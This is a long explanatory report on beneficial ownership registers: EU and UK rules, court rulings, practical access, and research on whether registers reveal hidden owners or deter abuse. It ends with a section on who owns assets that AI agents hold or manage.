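Transparency International EU traces the EU registers to a May 2015 directive that required every member country to set up a central register of the beneficial owners of companies, trusts and similar arrangements. Public authorities could search it without restriction, and gatekeepers such as banks, notaries and lawyers could use it to check their customers. Everyone else had to demonstrate a legitimate interest. The directive did not define "legitimate interest", so each country devised its own test, and some of the results were arbitrary.

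The 2018 directive dropped this condition for companies but kept it for trusts. Two months after the January 2020 compliance deadline, the campaign group Global Witness found that only six countries had a public register that met the directive's criteria, according to IFC Review's *EU states dragging their feet over financial transparency report finds*. Some countries made visitors identify themselves, pay a fee or download entries one at a time.

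Luxembourg opened its register in 2019. Visitors could look up a company's owners, but they could not search by a person's name to find that person's companies. Reporters at the French newspaper Le Monde used software to copy the entries, which let them and journalists in other countries search by owner. They published their findings as OpenLux in February 2021. Transparency International EU credits the investigation with exposing how Luxembourg's financial sector held the wealth of foreigners linked to corruption, embezzlement, organised crime and tax crime.

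Searching by company is enough for someone who already suspects a particular company, but not for someone who has a suspect's name and wants to know what else the suspect owns, or who wants to find out whether several apparently unrelated firms have the same owner. The 40 accounts in the earlier example pose the same problem. OpenLux depended on a copy of the whole register. At €4 per entry, Austria's price in 2025, copying 100,000 entries would cost €400,000.

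In 2020, for the first time in its history, Luxembourg struck off more companies than it registered. Some owners may have closed their companies to avoid appearing in the ownership register, but the timing doesn't prove it, since 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic.

A public register can also be useful to people in other countries. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the beneficiary of a major agricultural company.

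### The privacy argument

The challenge to public access also came from Luxembourg, where a court was hearing two cases against the body that runs the register, one brought by a person known as WM and the other by a company, Sovim SA. The Luxembourg court asked the Court of Justice whether public access was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. One argument against public access was that revealing owners' wealth and addresses could expose them to kidnapping.

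The Court ruled on 22 November 2022, in joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20, that public access to ownership data was not justified. It accepted that fighting money laundering is a legitimate aim and that transparency can serve it, but found that public access let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's financial situation, whatever their purpose. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership*, the Court also reasoned that strangers could use the data to build profiles of owners, and that preventing money laundering is mainly the job of public authorities and gatekeepers. The Court therefore considered public access a much more serious intrusion than the earlier system, without a large enough benefit to justify it. It added that the difficulty of defining a legitimate interest was no reason to stop requiring one for access.

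The Court still accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest, so the people behind OpenLux and the Czech investigation would qualify in principle. But they can no longer start searching without asking permission.

Transparency groups dispute the privacy argument. Transparency International EU points out that a register does not list an owner's net worth or a company's assets, and that owners can usually give a work address instead of a home address. It also argues that information about who owns a company is part of the public sphere, because companies rely on systems that the state provides. It calls the fear of kidnapping overstated and says there is no evidence that disclosure leads to violations of privacy or other basic rights.

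These replies are strongest on home addresses, which a register can easily leave out. They are weaker on wealth, because anyone who knows that a person owns 80% of a company can often look up its accounts and make a fair guess. The lack of evidence of harm is also only partly reassuring, because the victim of a fraud or a kidnapping may never find out where the criminal got their name.

Another reply is that the judgment dealt only with public access for the purpose of fighting money laundering. Tax Justice Network's *Privacy Washing and Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2024) criticises some defenders of secrecy for treating it as a ban on public access for any purpose. On the narrower reading, a country could still open its register for another reason, such as helping businesses comply with sanctions.

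Open Ownership, which advises governments on registers, takes a middle position in *Striking a balance*. It argues that everyone who can use the data to further a country's policies should have it when they need it, but that governments must weigh this access against the intrusion on owners' privacy. It adds that the right balance will change as technology does.

Transparency International's *Why are EU public registers going offline* reported at the time that Austria, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had quickly shut their registers to the public. At least eight countries in all suspended access, which also shut out journalists and campaigners. More than six months later, according to Tax Justice Network, nine countries still gave the public free access: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Latvia, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. France, Denmark and Slovenia have since moved to legitimate-interest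 access. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that had filed a complaint about the French register, says the head of France's data protection authority ordered the government to take it offline.

### Who has a legitimate interest?

The 2024 directive restores the 2015 condition but sets out how it should work. Applicants must have a legitimate interest in preventing or combating money laundering, terrorist financing or a "predicate offence" (a crime, such as corruption, that produces the money to be laundered).

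The groups presumed to have such an interest include journalists, civil society organisations and academics whose work is connected with money laundering, and people who may do business with the company in question (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *Two months on*). Applicants must still prove that they belong to one of these groups. Journalists and civil society organisations do not have to show a connection with a particular company, but a business checking a possible partner does.

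It remains unclear exactly who qualifies for access. Before the new rules took effect, a lawyer at Mishcon de Reya asked whether someone with a Twitter account, an academic post and a record of writing about beneficial ownership would get unlimited access. Under the directive, access seems to depend on whether the person's work is connected with fighting money laundering, which leaves the people who run the register to judge borderline cases. It is also unclear whether private claimants would qualify. The heirs who sued over the Modigliani painting wanted to recover their property, and they might have had to argue that this counted as combating a crime.

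Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) reproduces the main provisions. A successful applicant can see:

- the beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence
- the nature of the owner's interest and, for companies, its extent
- earlier owners, including those of companies dissolved in the previous five years
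- a description of the ownership or control structure.

The register must not alert a company that somebody has looked at its record. It logs searches, and beneficial owners can ask to see the log under data protection law, but the information they receive must not identify journalists or civil society organisations. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that under Estonia's planned rules, owners could learn that a journalist had checked their records but not which one. An owner who had just received questions from a reporter might still guess who it was.

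Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer a first application within 12 working days, which they can extend by another 12. An approved applicant gets a certificate valid for three years, and other EU countries must accept it as proof that the applicant belongs to one of the listed groups. Registers must answer the same person's later requests within seven working days. If each answer took the full seven days, someone who has to ask about one company at a time could need 35 working days, or seven weeks, to follow a chain of five companies. Journalists and campaigners should be able to avoid this delay, because the directive entitles them to search the register directly once they have established their interest, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

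Article 78 sets staggered deadlines for countries to put the directive into national law (European Union, *Article 78 Transposition*, 2024).

| Deadline | What countries must have in law |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | A basic right of access for anyone with a legitimate interest (Article 74) |
| 10 July 2026 | The detailed rules on who gets access, what they see, how they apply and which owners are exempt (Articles 11, 12, 13 and 15) |
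| 10 July 2027 | Most of the rest, including the rules on how registers collect and check information |
| 10 July 2029 | A single access point through which authorities can get information on real estate (Article 18) |

The 2027 changes should also affect what the registers contain. Register staff will be able to demand information from companies and their owners. They will also be able to inspect a company's premises if they doubt its entry (Wahl, 2024, *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*). Under the accompanying regulation, companies must report changes within 28 days and check their information every year. Gatekeepers must consult the register when they verify a customer's owners, and must invite the customer to correct any entry they conclude is wrong.

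### What the Court decided in 2026

Two further judgments have clarified how much openness the Court will accept. On 21 May 2026 it ruled on Italian trust mandates, under which a client keeps ownership of assets while a trust company administers them in its own name. Italy had classed these mandates as similar to trusts, so the trust companies had to report the beneficial owners to a special section of the business register. Third parties with a legitimate interest could apply to see this information. Several of the companies sued.

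The challengers lost on the main points. Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that the Court found access based on legitimate interest compatible with the Charter. Unlike access under the rules in the 2022 case, this access was limited to people with a relevant purpose, and owners facing serious and disproportionate risks could apply for an exemption. The Court also said that third parties add a layer of oversight and can help detect suspicious arrangements.

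The companies had also argued that the mandates were unlike trusts, because ownership never passed to the trust company. The Court replied that the mandates could hide a beneficial owner just as effectively. It considered what an arrangement does, whatever its legal form, and this approach could become relevant if people start to hold assets through software.

The Court did find one fault in the Italian system. Local chambers of commerce decided whether to exempt an owner from disclosure. If they refused, an Italian court could review the decision but not suspend it in the meantime, so an owner might win the case after the information had already been disclosed. The Court held that judges must be able to grant temporary protection.

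The second judgment, on 3 September, went against disclosure. Latvia published the names, identification numbers and contact addresses of all shareholders in public limited companies, and anyone could download the data in bulk without identifying themselves. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. EU law forbids putting such data online without conditions, even for a purpose that the EU recognises as in the general interest, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026).

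Latvia had defended the publication partly as a way to enforce sanctions, so the judgment casts doubt on the narrower reading of the 2022 ruling. *Ametnik rahustab*, an interview in the Estonian accounting publication Raamatupidaja, indicates that Latvia also relied on sanctions checks to keep its separate register of beneficial owners open. The two cases differ because minority shareholders may control nothing, and Latvia was publishing more personal detail about them than an ownership register needs. Still, the judgment makes it harder for a country to justify an open ownership register on sanctions grounds. In November Latvia began requiring people to justify requests for shareholders' personal data, according to *Латвия ограничит доступ к данным об акционерах* (2026), a report in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia.

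### What access is like in practice

In 2025 Transparency International tried to get ownership data from 14 EU countries that already had legitimate-interest systems. The table gives some of the results.

| Country | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | None | Immediate access with electronic ID |
| Belgium | None | Answer in under a week |
| France | None | Access after about 20 days |
| Austria | €4 per extract | Access after about 20 days |
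| Spain | None yet | Access for the group's Spanish branch after about six months |
| Germany | €1.65 plus VAT per extract | No answer after more than six months |
| Hungary | About €3.80 per extract | Refusal after four months |
| Ireland | None | Refusal |

Ireland refused the request because it did not show that the company had links to a convicted person or held assets in a high-risk country. Hungary wanted proof of close ties to the company, such as a family or business relationship. A journalist investigating a stranger would rarely have such ties, and might need the register to find out whether a company was linked to a criminal.

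Applicants also faced practical obstacles. Nearly all the online portals required an electronic ID from an EU country, which excluded most applicants from elsewhere, and Spain's login for these IDs did not work. Lithuania required a form with more than 20 questions. Finland charged €200 for an agreement giving general access. Only France and Spain gave every approved applicant access to the whole register, while Finland and Lithuania offered it under a contract. No country provided historical data, so applicants could not find out who had owned a company at the time of a suspicious deal.

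The 2024 directive should remove many of these obstacles, but countries have been slow to adopt it. In September 2025 the European Commission warned 11 of them over the first deadline, according to MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025). A year later it sent formal letters to 18 countries over the second deadline and gave them two months to reply. If it isn't satisfied with their answers, it can eventually take them to the Court of Justice.

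Abbott Pugh checked what the 18 had done by 25 November 2026, when the two months ran out. Only Austria had new rules in operation, with decisions within 12 working days and automated certificates valid across the EU. Greece had passed a law, but nobody could apply under it yet. Germany, the Netherlands and Poland had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a consultation and Estonia had announced a change of plan. He found no new steps in the other 11. France and Luxembourg are on the list even though they give some access, because their laws don't yet match all the required articles or they have not notified the Commission that the laws match.

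Estonia's register has stayed open because the country missed the deadline. The e-Business Register's notice *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* announced that only users approved by the finance ministry would be able to see ownership data and that the register would stop publishing it as open data files. The change did not happen, and in late November anyone could still search by company or by person, and so discover that two businesses had the same owner. The ministry has returned to the plan and is preparing a new law under which people would have to apply for its permission. Деловые ведомости's *Минфин вернулся к идее засекретить бенефициаров* (2026) reported that the finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, has promised to keep access as free as possible. Hájková's *Stát omezí přístup do evidence skutečných majitelů firem* reported that Czech ministries have also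 proposed restricting access to their country's register.

### The British registers

Britain launched an international campaign for ownership transparency in 2013, when it held the presidency of the G8 group of large economies. *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, from the defence think tank RUSI, notes that both main parties have supported the policy since then. Britain's own register has been public since 2016. Because Britain has left the EU, the 2022 ruling did not oblige it to close the register.

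British law calls the beneficial owner of a company a "person with significant control". The company must identify these people and report them to Companies House, the government agency that registers companies. Anyone can look up their names, nationalities, countries of residence, and months and years of birth, along with a contact address and the type of control they have. These are largely the same details that an approved applicant sees in the EU. The main difference is that users of the British register don't have to apply, and can download all of it and search it as the OpenLux reporters searched their copy.

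If Elm Court, which owned the flat in the earlier example, were British, it would have to report the client. But companies prepare their own entries, and for years Companies House accepted them with little checking. On 18 November 2025 it began phasing in identity checks. New directors must now prove who they are, and existing directors and persons with significant control were due to do so in stages over about a year. The checks make it harder to register an invented person, but a nominee can still pass them.

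If Halcyon had bought the flat directly, there would be no British company to file a report. Britain closed this gap in 2022 with a separate Register of Overseas Entities, which requires foreign companies that own British land to name their beneficial owners. The EU's new regulation will go further in July 2027. A company from outside the EU will have to register its owners if it:

- buys real estate in the EU
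- becomes the customer of a bank or other gatekeeper there
- wins a public contract
- buys a car for at least €250,000, or a boat or aircraft for at least €7.5 million.

Trusts are less visible in Britain than companies. The UK Government (2026) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that a trustee who holds more than 25% of a company's shares counts as a person with significant control. A beneficiary appears in the company register only if they have, or are entitled to, significant influence or control over the trust's activities. If Ana's trust for her three children owned a British company, the public would normally see the trustee but not the children. Most British trusts must list their beneficiaries in a separate register run by the tax authority, and outsiders must apply to consult it. The government has decided to extend that register to all overseas trusts that hold British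 land, and a review of asset ownership led by Baroness Hodge is considering trust transparency more widely.

### The Crown Dependencies

Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man are Crown Dependencies, with their own laws and large financial industries. They have ownership registers that their own authorities and regulated businesses can use. In 2019 they promised to make the data public. According to Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026), they then cited the legal challenge in the EU as a reason to stop, and pledged to follow the EU's legitimate-interest approach instead. None had such access in force by the EU's deadline of 10 July 2026, or when the report came out on 23 November.

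Their plans are also narrower than the EU's. The directive lists 11 categories of user, including foreign authorities. The islands propose to accept applications only from journalists and civil society organisations engaged in preventing money laundering, and from businesses that provide digital customer checks. They would consider each request separately, so nobody could browse the register for patterns. Investigating a predicate offence does not appear to qualify as a reason for access, which could exclude a reporter investigating a bribe without evidence that anyone laundered it.

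Applicants could also face reprisals, because beneficial owners will be able to ask who has looked at their data. Only Guernsey has confirmed that it will refuse to tell them. Guernsey also announced on 18 November that British law enforcement would get direct access to its register, according to Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026). Investigators would then no longer have to request each company's details and wait up to 24 hours.

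The islands do not plan to disclose past owners or the date someone became an owner. In the Modigliani case, such a register would have shown only the latest member of the Nahmad family to own the company.

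## Do ownership registers expose hidden owners or deter abuse?

Ownership registers have helped investigators who already had a lead, and a public register of foreign companies appears to have deterred some purchases of British property. There is much less evidence that the registered owners are the real ones. Accuracy, use and deterrence are separate questions, because a register can be accurate without anyone using it, and can deter cautious buyers even if it is inaccurate.

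### Are the entries true?

An entry can be false because it names a person who does not exist, or a real person who is standing in for someone else. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) mentions Jesus Christ and Donald Duck among the names fraudsters gave when registering companies.

The campaign group Global Witness searched the British register for suspicious patterns, and Tax Research UK's *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (2019) reproduces the results. Global Witness found 336,224 companies that declared no beneficial owner, and 487 that belonged to circular ownership structures. Another 6,711 had an owner who controlled more than 100 companies, which suggests that the owner is a nominee. These patterns are only warning signs, because a company in which nobody holds more than 25% may truthfully declare no owner, and a few people really do own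 that many companies.

*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026), a research note from the International Tax Observatory, examined how companies and individuals responded when Britain's identity checks began in November 2025. Once the requirement became binding, the share of people who had verified their identity rose by 46.2 percentage points among beneficial owners who were also directors. Among directors, the estimated increase ranged from 12.8 to 53.0 points.

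Some companies delayed the identity check by filing early. According to *ACSP and ID verification*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, existing directors and owners did not have to verify until their company's next confirmation statement, a yearly filing that confirms its details, was due. A company with a statement due in December could file it in early November, giving its directors about another year. Bomare and colleagues used early filing as their measure of avoidance and found that the new rule made companies 5.4 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to file early. Some of these companies may only have wanted to avoid an unfamiliar procedure, so early filing is weak evidence that any one of them had an owner to hide. Bomare and colleagues recommend that Companies House treat it as one risk signal among others.

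People can verify their identity directly with the government or through an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant or formation agent. Bomare and colleagues also ranked these providers by a risk score and found that the riskiest tenth had carried out 40.7% of delegated checks on beneficial owners based abroad. A high score does not prove that a provider's checks are bad, but foreign owners are the hardest for British authorities to question, and many of them rely on the providers that most need supervision.

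The largest effect in the study is among owners who are also directors, whose names are already linked to the company. That group excludes anyone who hides behind a hired director. If the same person also uses a nominee shareholder, both stand-ins can pass the identity check with their own passports.

### Who is missing from the overseas register?

The Register of Overseas Entities, which covers foreign companies that own British land, gives a better idea of how often the real owner is missing. Collin and colleagues used a February 2025 copy containing about 42,000 ownership declarations by 31,000 companies. Many companies had named another company as their owner, so the researchers traced each chain of owners until they reached a person, a British company or a dead end. They counted a British company as a success because they assumed the domestic register would name its owner.

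They found 9% of companies had filed no ownership information. For the rest, they removed two groups of likely nominees: people who gave an address in a tax haven, and people who appeared in the ownership chain only behind a trust management or nominee company.

| Companies with a visible owner | Registered in tax havens | Registered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before removing likely nominees | 73% | 66% |
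| After removing people with a tax haven address | 44% | 65% |
| After also removing people behind trust or nominee firms | 42% | 65% |

The tax haven companies looked like the more transparent group mostly because of people who were probably nominees. The 42% is a rough estimate, because the method counts a Jersey resident who openly owns a London flat through a Jersey company as a nominee but misses a nominee with an address in Paris. Even so, the fall from 73% is too large to ignore, and the share was below 60% in each of the five havens that hold most of the property: Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, the British Virgin Islands and Luxembourg.

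Many of the missing owners have broken no rule. The register did not originally show the public who had set up or benefited from a trust that owned a company, although people have been able to apply for trust information since 2025, according to Companies House's *How the register of overseas entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026). An owner with less than 25% need not appear. The register also leaves out property that foreign companies bought before 1999, and Transparency International UK identified 1,892 such properties.

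### Do investigators find people through registers?

Open Ownership's *Beneficial Ownership Transparency Evidence Centre* listed about 125 studies, investigations and other examples in October 2026. Its purpose is to collect material showing that ownership reforms lead to results, and nobody compiles the searches that led nowhere, so it is useful for learning how people use registers but can't reliably show how often their searches succeed.

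Individual cases show what the register added. U4 describes a British investigation into a consignment of glass eels bound for Hong Kong. The National Crime Agency had already connected the named recipient to a company. Companies House records then showed that the trafficker owned 80% of that company, which helped to convict the trafficker, whose alleged proceeds exceeded £53 million. The register revealed this link only because the trafficker had registered the stake openly. If a nominee had been registered instead, the same search would have produced the wrong name.

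The Czech case depended on who benefited from two trusts that held the shares of the conglomerate Agrofert. Andrej Babiš, then prime minister, had built up the company, and his connection with it was publicly known. The Slovak register showed that he was the sole beneficiary of both trusts, which contradicted the idea that they had separated him from the business. After a complaint, the European Commission confirmed a conflict of interest and suspended payments to Agrofert subsidiaries.

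Ownership data's contribution to larger investigations is harder to determine. Malaysia's anti-corruption agency used such data to pursue money stolen from the state fund 1MDB, and the country recovered assets worth about $270 million. But the agency also worked with the police and the central bank, and might have found some of the owners without the ownership data.

In the eel and Agrofert cases, investigators started with a company or a suspect and used the register to confirm a connection. The OpenLux reporters could search for new suspects only because they had copied the whole register.

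### Why two studies of the same American orders disagree

Registers might also deter abuse even if nobody looks them up. The first large test came in January 2016, when FinCEN announced disclosure orders for homes that companies bought without a mortgage. The orders required title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in their legal ownership, to report the people behind the company to FinCEN, which never published the names. The orders first applied to homes above $1 million in Miami-Dade County and $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN later extended them to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

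Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated in ProMarket (2018) that the value of cash purchases by companies fell by 66% after the first orders took effect. The drop equaled $45 billion a year, or about 7% of all spending on homes in their sample, which used sales data from the property company Zillow for 17 states and Washington, DC. Purchases also fell sharply in places the orders did not cover, which Hundtofte and Rantala attributed to fear of further regulation.

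*The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) used the same Zillow data over a longer period and found almost no effect. It compared 18 counties under the orders with similar counties not yet covered. Its main estimate is that the number of cash purchases by companies fell by about 4%, with a margin of error running from a fall of roughly 18% to a rise of roughly 12%.

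The studies disagree mainly because they identified companies differently. Hundtofte and Rantala relied on a two-letter code for buyer type and left out sales where it was blank. The code was missing for 46% of corporate buyers but less than 1% of individuals, and blanks became much more common in 2016, just as the orders began. If companies bought 100 homes in both 2015 and 2016, but 40 of the 2016 sales had no code, a researcher who dropped the blanks would wrongly find a 40% fall in company purchases.

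Collin and colleagues instead searched buyers' names for terms such as "LLC" and "Inc". They found about 4.5 million company purchases from 2015 to 2019, compared with 2.6 million using the codes. When they extended Hundtofte and Rantala's method to the end of 2019, company purchases seemed to return to their earlier level while the orders were still in force. Missing codes would explain that recovery, and they explain the fall in untargeted counties more simply than fear does.

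Searching by name also produces mistakes, for example when a family trust has "Properties" in its title. But such mistakes should be about as common before the orders as after, so they are unlikely to conceal a 66% fall, and the later study is more convincing.

Its other tests also suggest that the disclosure orders had little effect on buyers. Collin and colleagues found no cluster of prices just below the orders' thresholds, although the sales data do show one just below $1 million, where New York's "mansion tax" begins. Nor did buyers switch to trusts, which the orders did not cover. Company purchases fell in Miami after the first order, but so did purchases by individuals with mortgages, who had no reason to react.

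Collin and colleagues think it more likely that the orders did not worry buyers with something to hide than that there were few such buyers. By August 2019 title insurers had filed 23,659 reports, although the sales data contained at least 26,415 purchases that required one. FinCEN had examined only one of the 29 insurers, and it took more than two years to start sharing the reports systematically with other agencies. As of 2020, officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of the reports.

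### Did British disclosure deter offshore buyers?

Companies House describes the overseas register as a deterrent, and there is independent evidence that it was one. The government revived the plan for the register in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and opened the register that August. In *The End of Londongrad?*, Collin and colleagues tested whether purchases in England and Wales through tax haven companies fell by more than purchases through other foreign companies:

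effect = (change in purchases through havens) − (change in purchases through other countries)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all foreign companies equally, such as higher interest rates. The remaining difference should reflect the loss of secrecy, the main advantage tax havens had offered over other countries.

By this measure, purchases fell by about 3.6 properties a month for each haven, worth £4.8 million in total. Over 53 havens, that comes to £255 million a month, or about £5.6 billion by the end of 2023. Without the five largest havens, the £5.6 billion drops to only about £550 million. The fall itself is much more certain than its size, because it persisted when the researchers changed the list of havens or how they treated extreme values.

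The war could also explain the fall, since sanctions alone would have reduced Russian purchases. Purchases through havens popular with Russians did fall faster and further. To check whether these havens accounted for the whole result, the researchers removed them one at a time, starting with the most popular. On most measures, they could remove at least ten before the effect was no longer statistically significant. Purchases also continued to fall after the register opened in August.

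Existing owners mostly kept their properties. The number of properties held through tax havens fell from about 179,000 to 173,000, and sales did not rise noticeably. The law gave owners little reason to sell quickly, because a company that sold property after 28 February 2022 still had to identify its owners. But the researchers could not date sales to private individuals precisely, so they may have missed a short burst of selling. They found no effect on house prices.

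Collin and colleagues suggest that disclosure worked better in Britain than in the United States because the British register is public. Journalists have used it for dozens of stories, whereas American buyers had to fear only an agency that rarely acted. This explanation is plausible, but the policies also differed in other ways. The British law applied to existing owners as well as new buyers, carried a prison sentence of up to five years, and stopped a company from obtaining legal title to property until it registered. Comparing only two policies cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

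### Where can hidden owners go instead?

A fall in purchases through one kind of company does not prove that fewer people are hiding property, because owners may switch to another method or country, which economists call displacement. Suppose 100 people secretly own British homes through overseas companies, and a new register leads 30 of them to stop. Twelve move their homes into trusts, eight use British companies with nominee shareholders, and ten sell. A researcher who counts overseas companies will see a 30% fall, but only ten people have stopped hiding property in Britain, and some of them may have bought in Dubai instead.

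There is good reason to expect owners to move wealth into assets or places with weaker disclosure rules, because they did so after earlier rule changes. When governments began to exchange information about foreign bank accounts, they left out property. Collin and colleagues cite an estimate by Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry that people trying to avoid the exchange put up to $45 billion into British property through offshore companies between 2013 and 2016. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary of *Homes Incorporated*, Johannesen, Miethe and Weishaar found that offshore ownership of British property shifted towards places with low tax and low transparency after changes in policy on tax and ownership disclosure.

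Collin and colleagues tested whether owners switched from tax haven companies to British shell companies after the overseas register began. They flagged British companies with features common among shell companies, such as owners in tax havens, an address shared with many other firms, or formation less than three months before a purchase. If owners had switched, these companies should have bought more property in areas where tax haven companies had been popular. On most measures they did not, although one broader count of their transactions rose. The test could not detect owners who moved into trusts or bought abroad.

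Some owners can avoid disclosure even if their company stays on the register. A person who cuts a stake from 30% to 24% by giving shares to a relative may no longer be named. Others may have rearranged their holdings before they had to register. Mondaq's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact* reports that overseas companies will have to name people who stopped being beneficial owners between the announcement of the law and the company's registration. This should expose some last-minute changes if the companies answer truthfully.

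Among six havens with substantial property holdings, those where fewer companies had a visible owner tended to see smaller falls in the number of properties held. This pattern is consistent with well-hidden owners seeing no need to leave, but six cases are too few to establish a cause.

Displacement is easier when neighbouring registers are weak. British ministers praised five Overseas Territories for introducing searchable registers, but TaxWatch's *The transparency registers that weren't* found that one of the five registers did not exist. Another had raised its fees to more than eight times the level in the draft law. Some required applicants to supply evidence that a company was linked to money laundering.

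### Which features does the evidence favour?

There is strong evidence that Britain's identity checks made many more people prove who they were, because the change was large and had a clear starting date. Financier Worldwide's *Ambition and enforcement* reports that nearly four million people had done so. The checks should make it harder to register an invented person or use a stranger's name. This matters because the UK government's *Third report on the implementation and operation of parts 1 to 3* of its 2023 economic crime law attributes about half of all abuse of the register to fraud. The report also lists front directors and complicit service providers among the common forms of abuse, and identity checks alone don't stop either of these.

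There is little evidence that identity checks reveal the real owner. The overseas register has always required a regulated professional to verify owners' identities, yet most of its tax haven companies still had no visible owner once the researchers removed likely nominees. Checking ownership would mean asking who paid for the shares, who receives the income and who can sign for the bank account.

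There is moderate evidence that penalties help deter abuse. The British property law had an unusually effective penalty, because a company that did not register could not become the legal owner of what it had bought. Purchases declined under that law but not under the weakly enforced American orders. The shell company experiments also offer some support, since American formation agents became more careful when an email mentioned the tax authority. But no study has isolated the effect of penalties from that of publicity.

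Penalties can also fall on the wrong people. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 letters about missed identity checks between November 2025 and May 2026, when the register held about 5.5 million companies. The group wants tough enforcement. However, Law Debenture, which provides company secretarial services, describes the reported obstacles in *Companies House and ECCTA* as mostly practical, such as login problems and directors without biometric passports. Fining everyone who received a letter would punish many honest people. It would make more sense to start with companies that show other signs of risk, such as early filing combined with an owner who controls dozens of firms.

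Cross-checking a register against other data is the most promising way to find nominees, but it has the least evidence behind it. Denmark's financial intelligence unit has linked the company register to its database of suspicious transaction reports, according to U4. Its software can then look for clusters of companies and people who appear together. An analyst reading one report at a time would see only a single transaction. The 40 accounts in the earlier example would call for the same approach. In the United States, government auditors used ownership information to find firms with a common owner that had bid against each other for defence contracts to make the bidding look competitive.

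These examples show that cross-checking can expose connections that no single entry contains, but not how many it misses or how many honest businesses it flags. FATF's country evaluations gave only mixed support for combining sources. Cross-checking fails if a nominee has given every source the same false answer.

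## Who is the beneficial owner of assets that an AI agent holds or manages?

An AI agent cannot own anything under current law, so the money it handles belongs to some person or company. The human behind the money is fairly easy to find when the agent spends from a customer's bank account or works for an ordinary company. It is much harder when the agent forms a company by itself, or when only the agent can access a crypto wallet. Andres Knobel of Tax Justice Network proposes looking for whoever gains from the assets. This would help in some of the harder cases, but not if the agent keeps its earnings or gives them away.

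### How agents get access to money

In the simplest arrangement, an account holder gives an AI agent permission to use their account. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, describes a bank customer who asks an AI assistant to check her current account every day and move anything over $2,000 into savings. The customer remains the legal owner of the money, and the bank has her identity details on file. As *Delegation Rights* (2026) explains, the agent's authority comes from the account holder, not from a separate agreement with the platform.

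But the bank may not know that software made the transfer, or who instructed the software. Gorelov thinks American anti-money-laundering law might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* adds that existing payment systems are not well suited to checking whether a user authorised an agent to make a particular payment. Records of who instructed the agent and authorised its payments would matter most if the agent's operator had borrowed a friend's account, because the bank's customer file would then lead only to the friend.

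An agent may instead work through a company's account. The company then legally owns the money, and letting an agent make payments does not change who holds the company's shares. An investigator can consult the company register, the bank's customer due diligence file and, where one exists, an ownership register. A nominee on the share register is equally misleading whether an agent or an employee makes the purchases.

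Crypto wallets can leave much less detailed records. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments, can move its assets. The blockchain, the shared ledger that records these payments, usually shows addresses instead of names.

Products differ in who holds the private key that controls a wallet. In February 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase launched wallets that keep the key away from the agent, according to a blog post by BlockEden.xyz (2026), whereas its earlier toolkit had built key management into the agent. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a trial version of a wallet in which the agent keeps the key but the wallet's code records the user's address as the owner. At the other extreme, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside a sealed part of a computer, so that not even the person who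 launched them can extract the keys or sign in their place. The Spore.fun project has run blockchain agents secured this way since 2024. They hold their own wallets and issue crypto tokens to cover their running costs.

Holding the key to assets does not make an agent their legal owner, but if only the software has the key, there may be no document identifying the person or company that owns them. TON's wallet at least gives an investigator the owner's address. To link that address to a name, the investigator would usually need an exchange that had checked the customer's identity.

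The limits on an agent's spending can also be evidence of who controls the assets. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that wallets should give agents delegated authority, with spending caps, approved recipients and a way for the human to revoke access in an emergency. Whoever set the caps and can revoke access is a good candidate. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that software that confines an agent does not establish which legal person the agent acts for. For example, an employee might set the caps on an employer's behalf.

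### Four companies and three tests

Knobel, writing for Tax Justice Network, distinguishes four ways AI might help create or run a company. The ownership, control and benefit tests give clear answers for two of them.

In the first case, a person uses AI to invent an identity and registers a company under it. That person really owns the shares, makes the decisions and takes the profits, so all three tests lead to the same human once somebody discovers that the identity is fake.

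In the second case, AI chooses the names and countries of new companies and perhaps files the paperwork, while a human stays in charge. That human is again the beneficial owner under all three tests. Knobel compares this to making shelf companies for later sale and would regulate it the same way. The main change is how many companies one person can form.

The tests start to give different results when a human founds a company but leaves AI to run it. The founder passes the ownership test as long as they keep the shares, but Knobel doubts that a founder with no technical knowledge controls the company.

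This seems too generous to the founder, because it equates control with making the decisions. Someone who owns all of an engineering firm may understand nothing about engineering but can still replace the directors. The British rules described earlier count that power as control, even if the holder never uses it. A founder who can replace the AI with another system or a human manager has much the same power.

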